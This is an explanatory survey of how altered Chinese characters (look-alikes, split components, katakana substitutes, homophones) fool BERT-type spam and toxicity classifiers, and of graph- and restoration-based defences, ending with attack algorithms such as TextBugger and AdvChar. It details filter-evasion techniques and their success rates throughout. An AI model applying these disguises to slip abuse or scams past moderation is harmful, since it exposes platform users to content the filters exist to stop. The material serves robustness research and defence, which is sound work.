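# Altered Chinese characters as attacks on language models, and defences built on character structure

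## How Chinese characters can be altered, and why language models lose them

Character variation means replacing a Chinese character with another form that a reader can still trace back to the original. The writer may pick a character of similar shape, write the parts of a character separately, or borrow a look-alike symbol from another script such as Japanese. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) notes that Chinese internet users alter text for speed, for expressiveness and as a sign of group identity. Some also do it to get spam or abuse past automatic filters. Human readers usually recover the intended word, but language models often misjudge the altered text. Computer scientists therefore study character variation as an adversarial attack, a change to an input that makes a model err while the meaning for people stays the same. The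 attacks exploit characters' internal structure, and many defences try to give that structure back to the model.

### Strokes, components and code points

Chinese is written in characters rather than an alphabet. Each character stands for one syllable and usually has a meaning of its own, though many words consist of two characters. Characters are made of strokes, the single movements of a pen. The character 比 (bǐ, "compare") has four strokes and 此 (cǐ, "this") has six. Strokes form components, which recur across thousands of characters. In 科 (kē, "branch of study"), the left half is 禾 ("grain") and the right half is 斗 (an old measure for grain). Dictionaries file every character under one of its components, called the radical, which for 科 is 禾. Many components are also characters themselves, so anyone with a Chinese keyboard can type 禾 and 斗 separately.

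Mainland China introduced simplified characters in the 1950s, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau kept the traditional ones. The character for "joy" has five strokes in its simplified form, 乐, and fifteen in its traditional form, 樂. Other characters, such as 科 and 比, look the same in both sets. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, marks the tone of each syllable with an accent. Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, not counting differences in tone, so many characters sound alike.

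A computer stores each character as a number, without any of this structure. Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, assigns these numbers, called code points, which programmers write in base 16. For example, 比 is U+6BD4 and 此 is U+6B64. A font turns the number into a glyph, the visible shape, but a program that receives the text gets only the numbers.

### One sentence, altered five ways

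The sentence 科比的精神带来快乐 (Kēbǐ de jīngshén dàilái kuàilè) means "Kobe's spirit brings joy". On their own, its first two characters mean "branch of study" and "compare", but here they only represent the sound of the basketball player Kobe Bryant's name. Each row below changes one of the nine characters.

| Alteration | Altered sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike substitution | 科此的精神带来快乐 | 比 becomes 此 |
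| Character splitting | 禾斗比的精神带来快乐 | 科 becomes 禾斗 |
| Traditional form | 科比的精神带来快樂 | 乐 becomes 樂 |
| Cross-script substitution | 科比的精ネ申带来快乐 | 神 becomes the Japanese symbol ネ followed by 申 |
| Substitution by sound | 科笔的精神带来快乐 | 比 becomes 笔 (bǐ, "pen") |

Yang and colleagues sort alterations into eight kinds, including emoji and shuffled word order. The characters in their look-alike pair, 比 and 此, share a right half. A reader who sees 科此 does not recognise it as a word, but notices that it looks almost like 科比 and reads on. Removing a component can work in the same way. Yang and colleagues drop the left side of 池 ("pond") to leave 也 ("also"), and a sentence about clear water in a pond stays readable because few other words would fit the context.

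Splitting suits characters whose components stand side by side. Modern Chinese usually runs from left to right, so the components stay roughly where the reader expects them, though they take up more width: 精 becomes 米青, and 树 ("tree") becomes 木又寸. Other characters are harder to split because they have one component on top of another or contain a piece that nobody uses as a character by itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, a test of how well models moderate altered Chinese, warn that mechanically splitting a whole phrase can produce a string that people cannot identify either. A model's failure on such a string would reveal little about the model.

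Cross-script substitution often starts by splitting a character into parts. Wang and colleagues split 加 (jiā, "add") into 力口, then write the two parts in katakana, one of the Japanese scripts, as カロ. The shapes are similar because katakana grew out of abbreviated Chinese characters, and カ comes from the left half of 加 itself. In the Kobe sentence, the katakana ネ replaces 礻, the left half of 神. Latin letters, digits and other symbols can also be used when their shapes are close enough.

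Using the traditional form is a milder change, since 乐 and 樂 are two spellings of the same word. But writers seldom mix the two forms within a sentence, and a model trained mostly on simplified text has seen 樂 in fewer contexts. A writer can instead substitute a character that sounds the same but looks completely different, such as 笔 for 比, and a reader recovers the name by pronouncing it. Writers can also type the pinyin, such as "ke" for 科.

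Wang and colleagues showed two annotators 572 split or cross-script forms without any surrounding sentence and asked for the original character. The annotators named it correctly in 99.13% of 1,144 responses. That figure is somewhat generous because the team had already removed forms it judged unrecoverable. It also mostly reflects split forms. The annotators were correct on 100% of cross-script forms and 99.08% of split ones, which implies that only about thirty of the forms were cross-script.

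Whole sentences are harder to read. Yang and colleagues had four annotators rate altered sentences from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (fully readable) and dropped those that scored below 3. Sentences with traditional forms averaged 4.5, those with same-sounding characters 4.2, those with look-alikes 3.7 and those with split characters 3.5. So a person can recover nearly every split character and still find the sentence tiring to read.

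### From a character to a vector

A language model computes with lists of numbers, called vectors. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be characters, words or fragments. Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary, which identifies one row of a table. That row is the token's vector, and the model learns its values during training.

Most of the defences protect BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Google's Chinese version has a vocabulary of 21,128 tokens and treats each Chinese character as a separate token. In the standard size each vector holds 768 numbers, so the table *E* has 21,128 rows and 768 columns. If 比 has index *i* and 此 has index *j*, the model fetches rows *E<sub>i</sub>* and *E<sub>j</sub>*. This is equivalent to multiplying *E* by a vector that is 1 at the character's index and 0 everywhere else. Any two different characters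 have index vectors with a dot product of zero, however similar the characters look, so the lookup does not use the resemblance between 比 and 此.

Training then adjusts the rows according to the text that surrounds each character. The model picks up some information about components this way, because characters that share a radical often share a subject. For example, 河 ("river") and 湖 ("lake") both have the water radical and appear in similar sentences. But 比 and 此 are used differently in Chinese, so nothing in ordinary text leads the model to connect them.

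In the altered Kobe sentence, the later layers of the model receive the vector for "this" in the middle of a name. A strong model may still work out the name from the surrounding characters, but it can't also use the character's shape, as a person can. Splitting 科 into 禾 and 斗 has a similar effect. The model receives the vectors for "grain" and "measure", and the lookup contains no rule that the two side by side make 科. A model could learn the connection if its training text contained the split form often enough, but a writer can always split another character instead.

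Rare characters cause a separate problem. Unicode contains more than 90,000 Chinese characters, far more than BERT's vocabulary. BERT's tokeniser replaces any character missing from the vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so all missing characters receive the same vector. An attacker could exploit this with a very small change, such as replacing 吉 ("lucky") with its rare variant 𠮷 (U+20BB7), in which the second horizontal stroke is longer than the first instead of shorter. Most readers would take the variant for 吉 at a glance, but a model without it in its vocabulary would receive only the unknown token.

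Large language models mostly avoid the unknown token by falling back on bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes as the vocabulary, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. Most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, the common storage format. Frequent characters soon become single tokens, and frequent words such as 精神 may too, but rare characters can remain in pieces. The four bytes of 𠮷, for instance, may reach the model as several tokens.

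Representing characters as bytes does not recover their shape. The similar-looking characters 比 and 此 are E6 AF 94 and E6 AD A4 in UTF-8. They share a first byte because they are near each other in the Unicode chart, which follows the dictionary order of radicals. The bytes of 禾斗 also have no useful relation to those of 科, the single character that combines 禾 and 斗.

### Finer cutting does little harm by itself

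Altered text can break up a large model's familiar tokens, which could explain why the model fails on it. If 精神 normally arrives as one token, 米青神 forces the tokeniser to use smaller pieces. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of splitting alone by giving models unaltered questions with one token per character. On Chinese text, they tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on exam questions across many subjects (from 77.8% to 74.2%) and by 2.0 points on school mathematics problems (from 78.8% to 76.8%).

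Results in English are similar for capable models. When Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, split English mathematics problems into single letters, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.6% to 93.0%. Small models lost much more. Qwen3-0.6B, with about a fiftieth of the parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Zheng and colleagues also found larger losses in other model families than in Qwen, but they tested only Qwen on Chinese. The finding of little harm therefore applies only to fairly strong models, and for Chinese it rests on a single model.

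These tests split the question into smaller pieces but left every character intact, and the model could reassemble them. A look-alike substitution removes the original character, so no way of splitting 科此 produces the token for 比. A side result from Zhuo and colleagues fits this explanation. When they inserted the letter A after every character of a problem, accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two As each time. The tokeniser had been merging the single As with neighbouring letters into unrelated tokens. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced one token per character, which let the original letters keep their own tokens.

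*One Image, No Tokens* (2026) compares a model that looks up tokens by index with one that reads characters as pixels. It similarly states that corrupting a token in an index-based model destroys the token's identity entirely. The experiment corrupts a character by blanking it out. Substituting another character is arguably worse for the model, because it supplies a definite wrong meaning instead of leaving the meaning open.

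### What Unicode's own tools can repair

Text systems had to deal with look-alike symbols long before language models. Unicode can encode the letter ü, for example, either as one code point or as a u followed by a code point for the two dots. A standard procedure called normalisation converts such duplicates into one agreed form, and it helps with some Chinese characters too. Unicode's block of dictionary radicals contains a second 比, at U+2F50, which most fonts draw just like the ordinary one at U+6BD4. A filter that searches for the name 科比 by code point would miss it if it were written with the duplicate. The normalisation form NFKC replaces U+2F50 with U+6BD4, which restores the original text.

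Look-alikes from different scripts need another tool, since a Cyrillic а and a Latin a are different letters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides a table of confusable characters, which maps each listed symbol to a prototype that represents all the symbols that look like it. To compare two strings, a program normalises both, removes invisible characters, replaces every symbol with its prototype and normalises again. If the results match, the strings count as confusable. This method catches "paypal" written with a Cyrillic а, which readers cannot tell from the real name in common fonts.

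Normalisation with the Unicode Consortium's table of confusable characters cannot undo a swap between 比 and 此. The Consortium left out any pair that always looks distinct at common sizes, and 此 has two more strokes than 比, although a hurried reader may miss the difference. Both characters are also very common, so a table that mapped 此 to 比 would corrupt every legitimate sentence containing 此 ("this"). The right correction depends on the rest of the sentence, which normalisation does not take into account.

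The table was built to compare names such as web addresses and user accounts, and the Unicode Consortium warns against using it to clean up text. For example, it maps the digit 1 to the letter l, which would corrupt numbers in the text. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo counts about 6,565 mapped characters, including 31 that the table and NFKC convert differently. A developer who applies both has to decide which conversion to use for those 31.

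Cross-script substitution in Chinese falls between these cases. A table that paired katakana with similar components could turn カロ back into 力口, but a symbol-by-symbol mapping does not join the two parts into 加. A check for mixed scripts does not help much either. The Unicode Consortium designed its check to accept normal Japanese, so it counts Chinese characters and katakana together as a single writing system. 科比的精ネ申带来快乐 therefore passes, though it would fail if ネ were replaced with a Cyrillic letter.

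Traditional forms are easier to undo. Ordinary conversion software can turn them into simplified characters with few errors, because most traditional characters have only one simplified counterpart. Normalisation does not help here, since it leaves 樂 and 乐 as separate characters. Undoing splitting, look-alikes and substitution by sound requires knowledge of how characters are built or pronounced.

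### Training, attacking and scoring a model

In pre-training, the first of its two training stages, BERT learns to predict hidden tokens in a large amount of text from the words on both sides. This is called masked-word training. The original recipe selects 15% of the tokens for prediction, hides most of those, and replaces a tenth of them with random tokens, so BERT is trained on some wrong characters. But a random character seldom resembles the right one, so this teaches the model nothing about shape. The public page for WeChatAI's *RoCBert*, a 2022 Chinese BERT trained to withstand attacks, demonstrates the same task on altered text. It gives a sentence about Paris being the capital of France, with one character replaced by pinyin and another swapped for a different character, and leaves one character of "France" for the model to fill in.

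The second stage is fine-tuning. Developers add a small output layer to the pre-trained model and continue training it on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked positive or negative. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pre-training, and a defence applied at this stage can improve an existing BERT. A defence that changes pre-training requires training a new model.

An attack on a trained classifier assumes that the correct answer has not changed. In *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wang (2024) states this as a rule for testing moderation software, under which a toxic sentence should still count as toxic after a change that preserves its meaning. If an alteration makes the sentence unreadable, the rule no longer applies, and an attack that appears to succeed may actually have failed.

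In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal values and can calculate which change to the input would change the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the output, which may include a confidence score or just a label. A spammer facing a commercial filter is normally in the black-box position. Yang and colleagues also point out that ordinary users who know the language can alter a word by hand without knowing anything about the model.

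Three figures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered text. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack makes the model's answer wrong. Modification rate is the share of characters that the attack changes. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right, and an attacker alters those 900 and flips 450 of the answers. Clean accuracy is 90%, the attack success rate is 50%, and accuracy under attack, the share of all reviews still classified correctly, is 45%. Some studies report only accuracy under attack, so a low number can reflect a strong attack or a classifier that was already poor.

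Changing one of the nine characters in the Kobe sentence is a modification rate of 11%. Higher rates usually make an attack more likely to succeed but also make the text harder to read, so Yang and colleagues kept theirs below 30% on average. The success rates of two attacks are hard to compare if one altered twice as much text as the other.

Moderation studies need further measures, because a filter that flags everything catches every altered insult. They must report both the detection rate, which is the share of harmful texts that a model flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

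Most of the experiments on BERT-type models use public test sets from a small group, and few of those have anything to do with abuse:

| Test set | Texts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | Reviews of hotels, books and laptops | Decide whether a review is positive or negative |
| TNEWS | Short news headlines from the Toutiao platform | Assign a topic |
| AFQMC | Pairs of customer questions from Ant Financial | Decide whether both questions mean the same |
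| THUCNews | Sina news articles, collected at Tsinghua University | Assign a topic |
| DMSC | Short film comments from the Douban website | Judge the sentiment or rating |
| OCNLI | Pairs of sentences written for the test | Decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither |

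## Camouflaged spam and the first character graphs, 2019 to 2021

Much of the early work on altered characters came from Alibaba, whose shopping sites had a spam problem. *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes the spam on Xianyu, the company's app for second-hand goods. Buyers and sellers haggle in public comments, where spammers post advertisements to lure people into risky deals elsewhere. Xianyu's filter lost accuracy over time as some spammers reworded their offers and others replaced keywords with rare characters, typos or abbreviations that a buyer could still read.

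Email filters had gone through the same cycle. Early filters searched for words such as "free", so spammers wrote "f-r-e-e" instead. According to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), spammers replaced such tricks with newer ones once developers had retrained the filters.

Xianyu's researchers responded with a model that combined each comment's text with information about its author, the item under which it appeared and similar comments elsewhere on the app. They set each model's threshold so that 90% of the comments it flagged were spam. At that setting, the existing filter caught 54.9% of the spam and the new model caught 71.0%. Links between similar comments helped with altered ones in particular, because spammers posted much the same advertisement from many accounts. But a filter that receives a single text message may have only the characters to work with.

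### StoneSkipping's three kinds of resemblance

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping*, tried to capture similarities between characters that code points don't record. Their system, StoneSkipping, starts from a variation graph, a network linking characters that look or sound alike. The graph has 25,949 characters and three kinds of link, each weighted by degree of similarity.

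| Kind of link | Example | Number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Pinyin | 裸 ("bare") is luo3 and 锣 ("gong") is luo2 | 1,508,768 |
| Strokes | 裸 is 4523425111234 and 课 ("lesson") is 4525111234 | 373,803 |
| Zhengma | 裸 is WTKF and 课 is SKF | 5,822,480 |

The pinyin links are based on comparing whole syllables, including a digit for the tone. The stroke code has one digit for each stroke in writing order, such as 1 for a horizontal stroke and 2 for a vertical one. All ten digits of 课 appear in the same order among the thirteen of 裸, and the last eight are identical because both characters have 果 on the right. Zhengma is a keyboard input method that represents components by letters. StoneSkipping compares these letters with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared letters by the number of distinct letters in the two codes combined. WTKF and SKF share two of five distinct letters, so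 their score is 0.4.

Jiang and colleagues write that a character has 297 variants on average and 2,332 at most. The average matches the number of links in the graph divided by the number of characters. The variants are therefore possible disguises, three quarters of them from Zhengma codes alone. A spammer who wants customers to understand the message will use only a few.

### Learning a vector for each character

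A classifier can't use a list of links directly, so the next step turns each node into a vector. A widely used method comes from Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*. It builds on skip-gram, an earlier technique that adjusts a word's vector until it predicts the words nearby. A graph has no sentences, so node2vec generates substitutes by random walks. It starts at a node, follows a random link, then another, and records the nodes along the way. If node *n* occurs near node *u* on a walk, the model gives it the probability

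Pr(*n* | *u*) = exp(*f*(*n*) · *f*(*u*)) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*f*(*v*) · *f*(*u*)),

where *f* assigns each node its vector and the sum runs over all nodes. Training raises this probability for nodes that occur together, which pulls their vectors in similar directions. Because the full sum would take too long, training compares each true neighbour with a few random nodes instead.

Two settings, *p* and *q*, steer the walk. Suppose it has just gone from node *t* to node *v*. Going back to *t* has weight 1/*p*, moving to a neighbour of *v* that is also linked to *t* has weight 1, and moving further away has weight 1/*q*. If the links have their own weights, the method multiplies by those too. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, a step outward is twice as likely as a step back. Grover and Leskovec tried this on a network of the people in *Les Misérables*, linking those who appear together. A *q* of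 0.5 grouped people from the same sub-plot. A *q* of 2, which keeps the walk near its start, grouped people by their position in the network, for example putting together those who connect different sub-plots.

Walks on a variation graph repeatedly pass between characters that resemble each other, so 比 and 此 can end up with similar vectors. The walks also capture disguises that take two steps. 比 looks like 此, which sounds like 词 (cí, "word"), so 比 and 词 may occur on the same walk even without a direct link between them.

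StoneSkipping uses its own version of this method, taking ten walks of 80 steps from each character, about 260,000 walks in all. It sorts the characters on these walks into 500 "variation families". Each family is a probability distribution over characters, like a topic in a topic model. During training, the model learns to use a character and its family together to predict the neighbouring characters and their families. The final graph vector joins the character's own vector to an average of the family vectors, weighted by how strongly the character belongs to each family. Jiang and colleagues added the families to give common patterns of variation more weight than rare ones, which spammers have little reason to use if readers can't follow them.

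The system then mixes this graph vector **G** with a vector **T** that skip-gram has learned from ordinary text:

**P** = σ(**W**[**G**, **T**] + **b**)

**N** = **P** ⊙ **T** + (1 − **P**) ⊙ **G**

The function σ maps each value of **P** to the range 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors position by position. Where **P** is 0.9, the result **N** takes nine tenths of its value from the text vector and one tenth from the graph vector. Training sets **W** and **b**, so the mixture can differ from character to character. A two-layer LSTM, a network that carries information forward as it reads a sequence, then processes the text in both directions to add context. A small classifier labels the message as spam or not spam.

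### Disguises absent from the training data

Spammers invent new substitutions faster than a company can label examples. Jiang and colleagues simulated this by training a classifier only on messages with original characters and putting all the altered messages in the test set. The classifier might learn that 红 ("red") is common in a certain kind of spam, then encounter 江 ("river") in its place. The text vector of 江 reflects the meaning "river", but its graph vector is close to that of 红, so the classifier can still recognise the pattern.

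Professionals had labelled the two datasets by hand. One had 48,884 text messages for training and 48,896 for testing, and its spam was mostly false advertising and scams. The other had 37,299 product reviews for training and the same number for testing, and its spam was mostly abuse. Slightly under half the texts in each dataset were spam. The researchers compared StoneSkipping with thirteen other methods, including general text vectors, vectors built from Chinese components or strokes, other ways of learning from the same graph, and Pycorrector, a free spelling corrector.

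| Method | Messages: accuracy | Messages: F1 | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, text only | 80.7% | 0.765 | 69.3% | 0.560 |
| Pycorrector | 78.2% | 0.727 | 68.8% | 0.549 |
| node2vec on the variation graph | 83.5% | 0.802 | 79.2% | 0.736 |
| StoneSkipping, graph vectors only | 83.9% | 0.827 | 81.2% | 0.756 |
| StoneSkipping, complete | 85.1% | 0.832 | 85.4% | 0.822 |

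Most of the gain over skip-gram came from the graph. Ordinary node2vec vectors added 2.8 points of accuracy on messages and 9.9 on reviews. The complete system added a further 1.6 and 6.2 points, so its other components made a real difference only on reviews, which Jiang and colleagues describe as having richer content and more complex variations.

They also conclude that every other baseline beat Pycorrector. Their figures support this for reviews, but on text messages Pycorrector beat five of the other twelve baselines.

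The scores cover altered and unaltered texts together, so they do not separately measure how often the system recognised a disguise. BERT was already available but was not among the baselines. The training rule also makes the task harder than it would be in practice, where a filter would have at least some altered spam to learn from.

### AdvGraph: attaching the graph to older classifiers

Li, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation*, kept the graph and discarded most of the rest. Their system, AdvGraph, links two characters by sound if their pinyin is identical or becomes identical after the removal of one letter, as with shan and shang. For shape, it draws each character as an image of 24 by 24 pixels and passes the image through a small neural network. People had labelled 10,000 triplets from 3,000 common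 characters to train that network. Each triplet had a character *x*, a similar one *x*<sup>+</sup> and a dissimilar one *x*<sup>−</sup>, and training reduced the sum of

max(0, ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*<sup>+</sup>)‖² − ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)‖² + α),

where *h* is the network's output. A triplet adds nothing to the sum once the dissimilar character is further away than the similar one by the margin α. AdvGraph then links every character to its ten nearest look-alikes. RoChBert, a later defence for BERT, enlarged this graph and criticised its measure of shape, and another called CHANGE labelled the links by type of resemblance.

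The links have no direction, since 比 is as much a variant of 此 as 此 is of 比. Standard node2vec turns the graph into vectors. One network processes the graph vectors of a text, a second processes its ordinary text vectors, and the output layer receives both results side by side. Li and colleagues did this with two common classifiers, TextCNN, which scans short runs of characters for telling patterns, and BiLSTM, which processes the text in both directions. The graph vectors have to be computed only once, and other Chinese models can reuse them.

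The test data included film comments from DMSC and 100,000 comments from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, half of which were spam. On ordinary Taobao comments, AdvGraph left TextCNN's accuracy at 92.8% and raised BiLSTM's from 89.3% to 91.4%. Li and colleagues then collected 1,000 spam advertisements and 1,000 negative film comments that real users had disguised, and checked by hand that each contained at least one altered word.

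| Classifier and disguised texts | No defence | Spelling correction | AdvGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN, spam advertisements | 63.0% | 75.8% | 91.6% |
| BiLSTM, spam advertisements | 61.8% | 74.3% | 89.8% |
| TextCNN, film comments | 66.9% | 73.4% | 85.7% |
| BiLSTM, film comments | 62.2% | 71.5% | 83.9% |

Accuracy here is a detection rate, because every advertisement was spam and every film comment was negative. The results on ordinary comments make it unlikely that AdvGraph was flagging more of everything, but they don't show how it handles an honest customer's typos, which can look much like deliberate disguise.

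Li and colleagues also attacked the complete system with TextBugger, a program that finds the words that most influence a classifier's confidence and alters them. It could change at most four words in texts of about 40 characters. The attack succeeded 70% to 77% of the time without a defence and 39% to 43% of the time with AdvGraph. Spelling correction barely helped, with a success rate of 67% to 76%. The attacker could query the corrector along with the classifier, and so find alterations that the corrector failed to repair.

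### TextShield: restoring the text first

A year before AdvGraph, several of the same researchers tried a more elaborate defence. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) treats altered Chinese as a foreign language and trains a translation model to turn it back into ordinary Chinese. An encoder reads the altered sentence, and a decoder writes a restored version one character at a time, consulting the relevant parts of the altered sentence for each character. The training data for each task was two million pairs of altered and original sentences. A program altered the sentences in six ways: inserting a meaningless symbol, writing a character in pinyin, splitting it, using its traditional form, and substituting a look-alike or a sound-alike.

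The classifier then receives the restored sentence with three vectors for each character. Skip-gram produces one vector for meaning and another, from the text's pinyin, for sound. A small image network, trained together with the classifier, produces the vector for shape. Characters with similar images tend to get similar shape vectors, and the method uses this instead of explicit links between characters.

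TextShield's tests used abusive and pornographic comments from Weibo, Taobao and other sites. On unaltered text, TextShield changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. Li and colleagues also collected 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic texts that users had already disguised. The table shows TextCNN's accuracy on these texts, with the three character vectors joined before the classifier processes them.

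| Defence | Abuse, one alteration | Abuse, more than three | Pornography, one alteration | Pornography, more than three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 45.8% | 49.6% | 39.8% |
| Pycorrector | 49.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| Character vectors only | 79.0% | 73.6% | 75.3% | 71.8% |
| Restoration only | 85.7% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Both | 92.3% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 90.1% |

Restoration helped more than the vectors did, and the two together helped most. But restoration needs a translation model to process every incoming text, whereas AdvGraph only looks up a second vector for each character. These papers don't show whether TextShield or AdvGraph is more accurate, because Li and colleagues compared AdvGraph with the spelling corrector Pycorrector and not with TextShield. Pycorrector added almost 13 points on the disguised Taobao advertisements but less than one on abusive comments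 with a single alteration.

### How a wrong correction reaches the classifier

A classifier that runs after a restoration step receives only the corrected text, so it cannot check the correction against the original. Suppose a corrector changed 科此 in the altered Kobe sentence to 科技 ("technology") instead of 科比 ("Kobe"). The result, which means "the spirit of technology brings joy", is fluent Chinese, but it has lost both the name and the odd character that was a clue to it. Vectors for shape and sound would not help the classifier recover the name, since 技 does not resemble 比.

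Pycorrector made mistakes of this kind even on unaltered text. It took some toxic words for spelling errors and replaced them, and TextCNN's accuracy fell from 88% to 84% on abuse and from 90% to 88% on pornography. On the disguised abusive texts, Pycorrector raised the word error rate from 29.2% to 31.9%. This rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate a text from the correct version, divided by the correct version's length.

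An alteration that the translation model misses does less damage, because the classifier can still use its shape or sound. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an insulting book review that contained three alterations. BiLSTM classified the disguised text as normal with 71.3% confidence. The translation model repaired two of the alterations but missed the third, after which an ordinary classifier labelled the text toxic with 74.2% confidence. Adding the vectors for shape and sound raised confidence to 98.2%, almost the same as for the undisguised review.

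Later researchers have continued to use both ideas. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) restores disguised words using a graph of same-sounding characters and a list of toxic terms, and still describes such restoration in Chinese as largely unexplored. *GCC-Spam* (2025) builds a network of similar characters into a spam detector, and *ReCAST* (2026) includes restoration in training a classifier for disguised text messages.

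### Real disguises and synthetic ones

TextShield's researchers measured restoration on both machine-made and real disguises, and the real ones were much harder to undo.

| Texts | Word error rate before | Word error rate after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-altered abuse | 19.8% | 5.1% | 74% |
| User-altered abuse | 29.2% | 12.2% | 58% |
| Machine-altered pornography | 19.9% | 5.6% | 72% |
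| User-altered pornography | 33.7% | 19.7% | 42% |

The machine-altered texts came from the same program that had produced the training pairs, so they mainly tested whether the model could reverse that program's changes. Real users also altered more of each text. A defence that has good results only on synthetic attacks may therefore do considerably worse in real use.

The real texts also show which alterations people choose. More than 98% of the examples fitted one of the six types. Inserted symbols and pinyin were by far the most common, and traditional forms were the rarest, probably because moderation services convert them automatically. By contrast, when TextBugger attacked the defended classifiers, it rarely used inserted symbols, which had little effect, and was most successful with misspelled pinyin. Tests that rely on such a program therefore poorly represent the mixture of alterations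 a filter will receive.

The character graphs in StoneSkipping and AdvGraph link single characters to single characters, so neither has a node for a string of pinyin or an inserted symbol. AdvGraph still did well on 1,000 real advertisements, but Li and colleagues do not break down those results by type of alteration.

The real samples also have gaps. TextShield's data collection began with labels from GreenNet, Alibaba's own moderation service, and people then checked those labels. Disguises that fooled both GreenNet and the human checkers are probably missing. All the samples also date from before the new defences, when spammers had no reason to work around them.

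TextShield tested its defence against the attack program TextBugger in two ways. Altered texts that had fooled an undefended TextCNN fooled the full TextShield model only about 9% of the time. When TextBugger could query the TextShield model directly, its success rate rose to 22% on abuse and 24% on pornography, compared with 84% or more without a defence. Four commercial moderation services, including GreenNet, failed on between 81% and 94% of attacked texts.

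The program had some advantages over a spammer, since it received a confidence score for each of about 60 queries per text, while a spammer may learn only whether a comment stays up. But it could use only the six kinds of alteration in the translation model's training data, whereas a spammer whose messages are blocked can invent new kinds.

None of these studies followed spammers after a filter changed. Xianyu came closest, because it ran its model on live comments, rebuilt its comment graph daily and used successful complaints from punished users as new training data. But its live comparison measured only how much spam each model caught, not how spammers changed their messages in response.

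## Attack algorithms against Chinese BERT classifiers

TextBugger is one of many programs that search automatically for an alteration that fools a classifier. From 2020, researchers used such programs to attack Chinese BERT models and reported success rates of up to 100%. Those rates mean little unless people can still understand the altered texts, and the researchers checked this, some more carefully than others.

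### Which word to change first

In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) divide an attack into four parts: a goal, a set of possible replacements, limits on acceptable changes, and a search method. The goal of an untargeted attack is any wrong answer, while the goal of a targeted attack is a specific one that the attacker picks in advance. Searching is hard because a text of *n* words, each with *S* possible replacements, has (*S* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 altered versions. With five replacements for each of its nine characters, the Kobe sentence would have about ten million.

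Most programs therefore rank the words first. They delete or mask one word at a time, submit what remains, and record how far the classifier's confidence in the correct answer falls. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a hotel review is positive. Without "comfortable" its confidence drops to 60%, and without "room" only to 94%. The program starts with "comfortable", tries the replacements, and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. It then works down the ranking in the same way until the answer changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) refine the ranking by also measuring how much a masked-word model's guesses vary at each position.

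### A search through character vectors

An attacker with access to the model's internal values can use them to compute which characters to replace and what to replace them with. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents a program for this called AdvChar. It adds a small change δ to the vectors of a text's characters, then maps each shifted vector back to the character whose own vector is nearest. Most shifts are too small to bring a vector closer to another character's, so those characters stay the same. A few characters are replaced, which produces the altered text *x*′.

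AdvChar looks for the δ that minimises

*L*(δ) = ‖δ‖ + *c* · *g*(*x*′).

The first term is the size of the change, and the second measures how far the attack is from its goal. The constant *c* sets how much the goal matters compared with keeping the change small. For an untargeted attack,

*g*(*x*′) = max(*z*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*′) − max<sub>*i*≠*y*</sub> *z*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*′), −κ),

where *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the classifier's score for class *i* and *y* is the correct class. While the correct class leads, *g* is positive. Once another class overtakes it, *g* turns negative, and it stops falling when the wrong class leads by κ. A larger κ therefore makes the program look for more confident mistakes. The program repeats the cycle up to 100 times, each time mapping the vectors to characters, running the classifier and adjusting δ. BERT itself does not change.

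The researchers attacked two classifiers. One sorted Sina news headlines into 14 topics, and the other sorted descriptions of financial WeChat accounts, about 94 characters long on average, into 11 types. The table gives the results for *c* = κ = 5. For comparison, they replaced two characters of each headline, or three of each description, at random.

| | News headlines | WeChat descriptions |
|---|---|---|
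| Accuracy before the attack | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Success rate, any wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
| Characters changed on average | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Success rate, one chosen wrong answer | 94.1% | 100% |
| Characters changed on average | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Success rate of random replacement | 4.0% | 0.6% |

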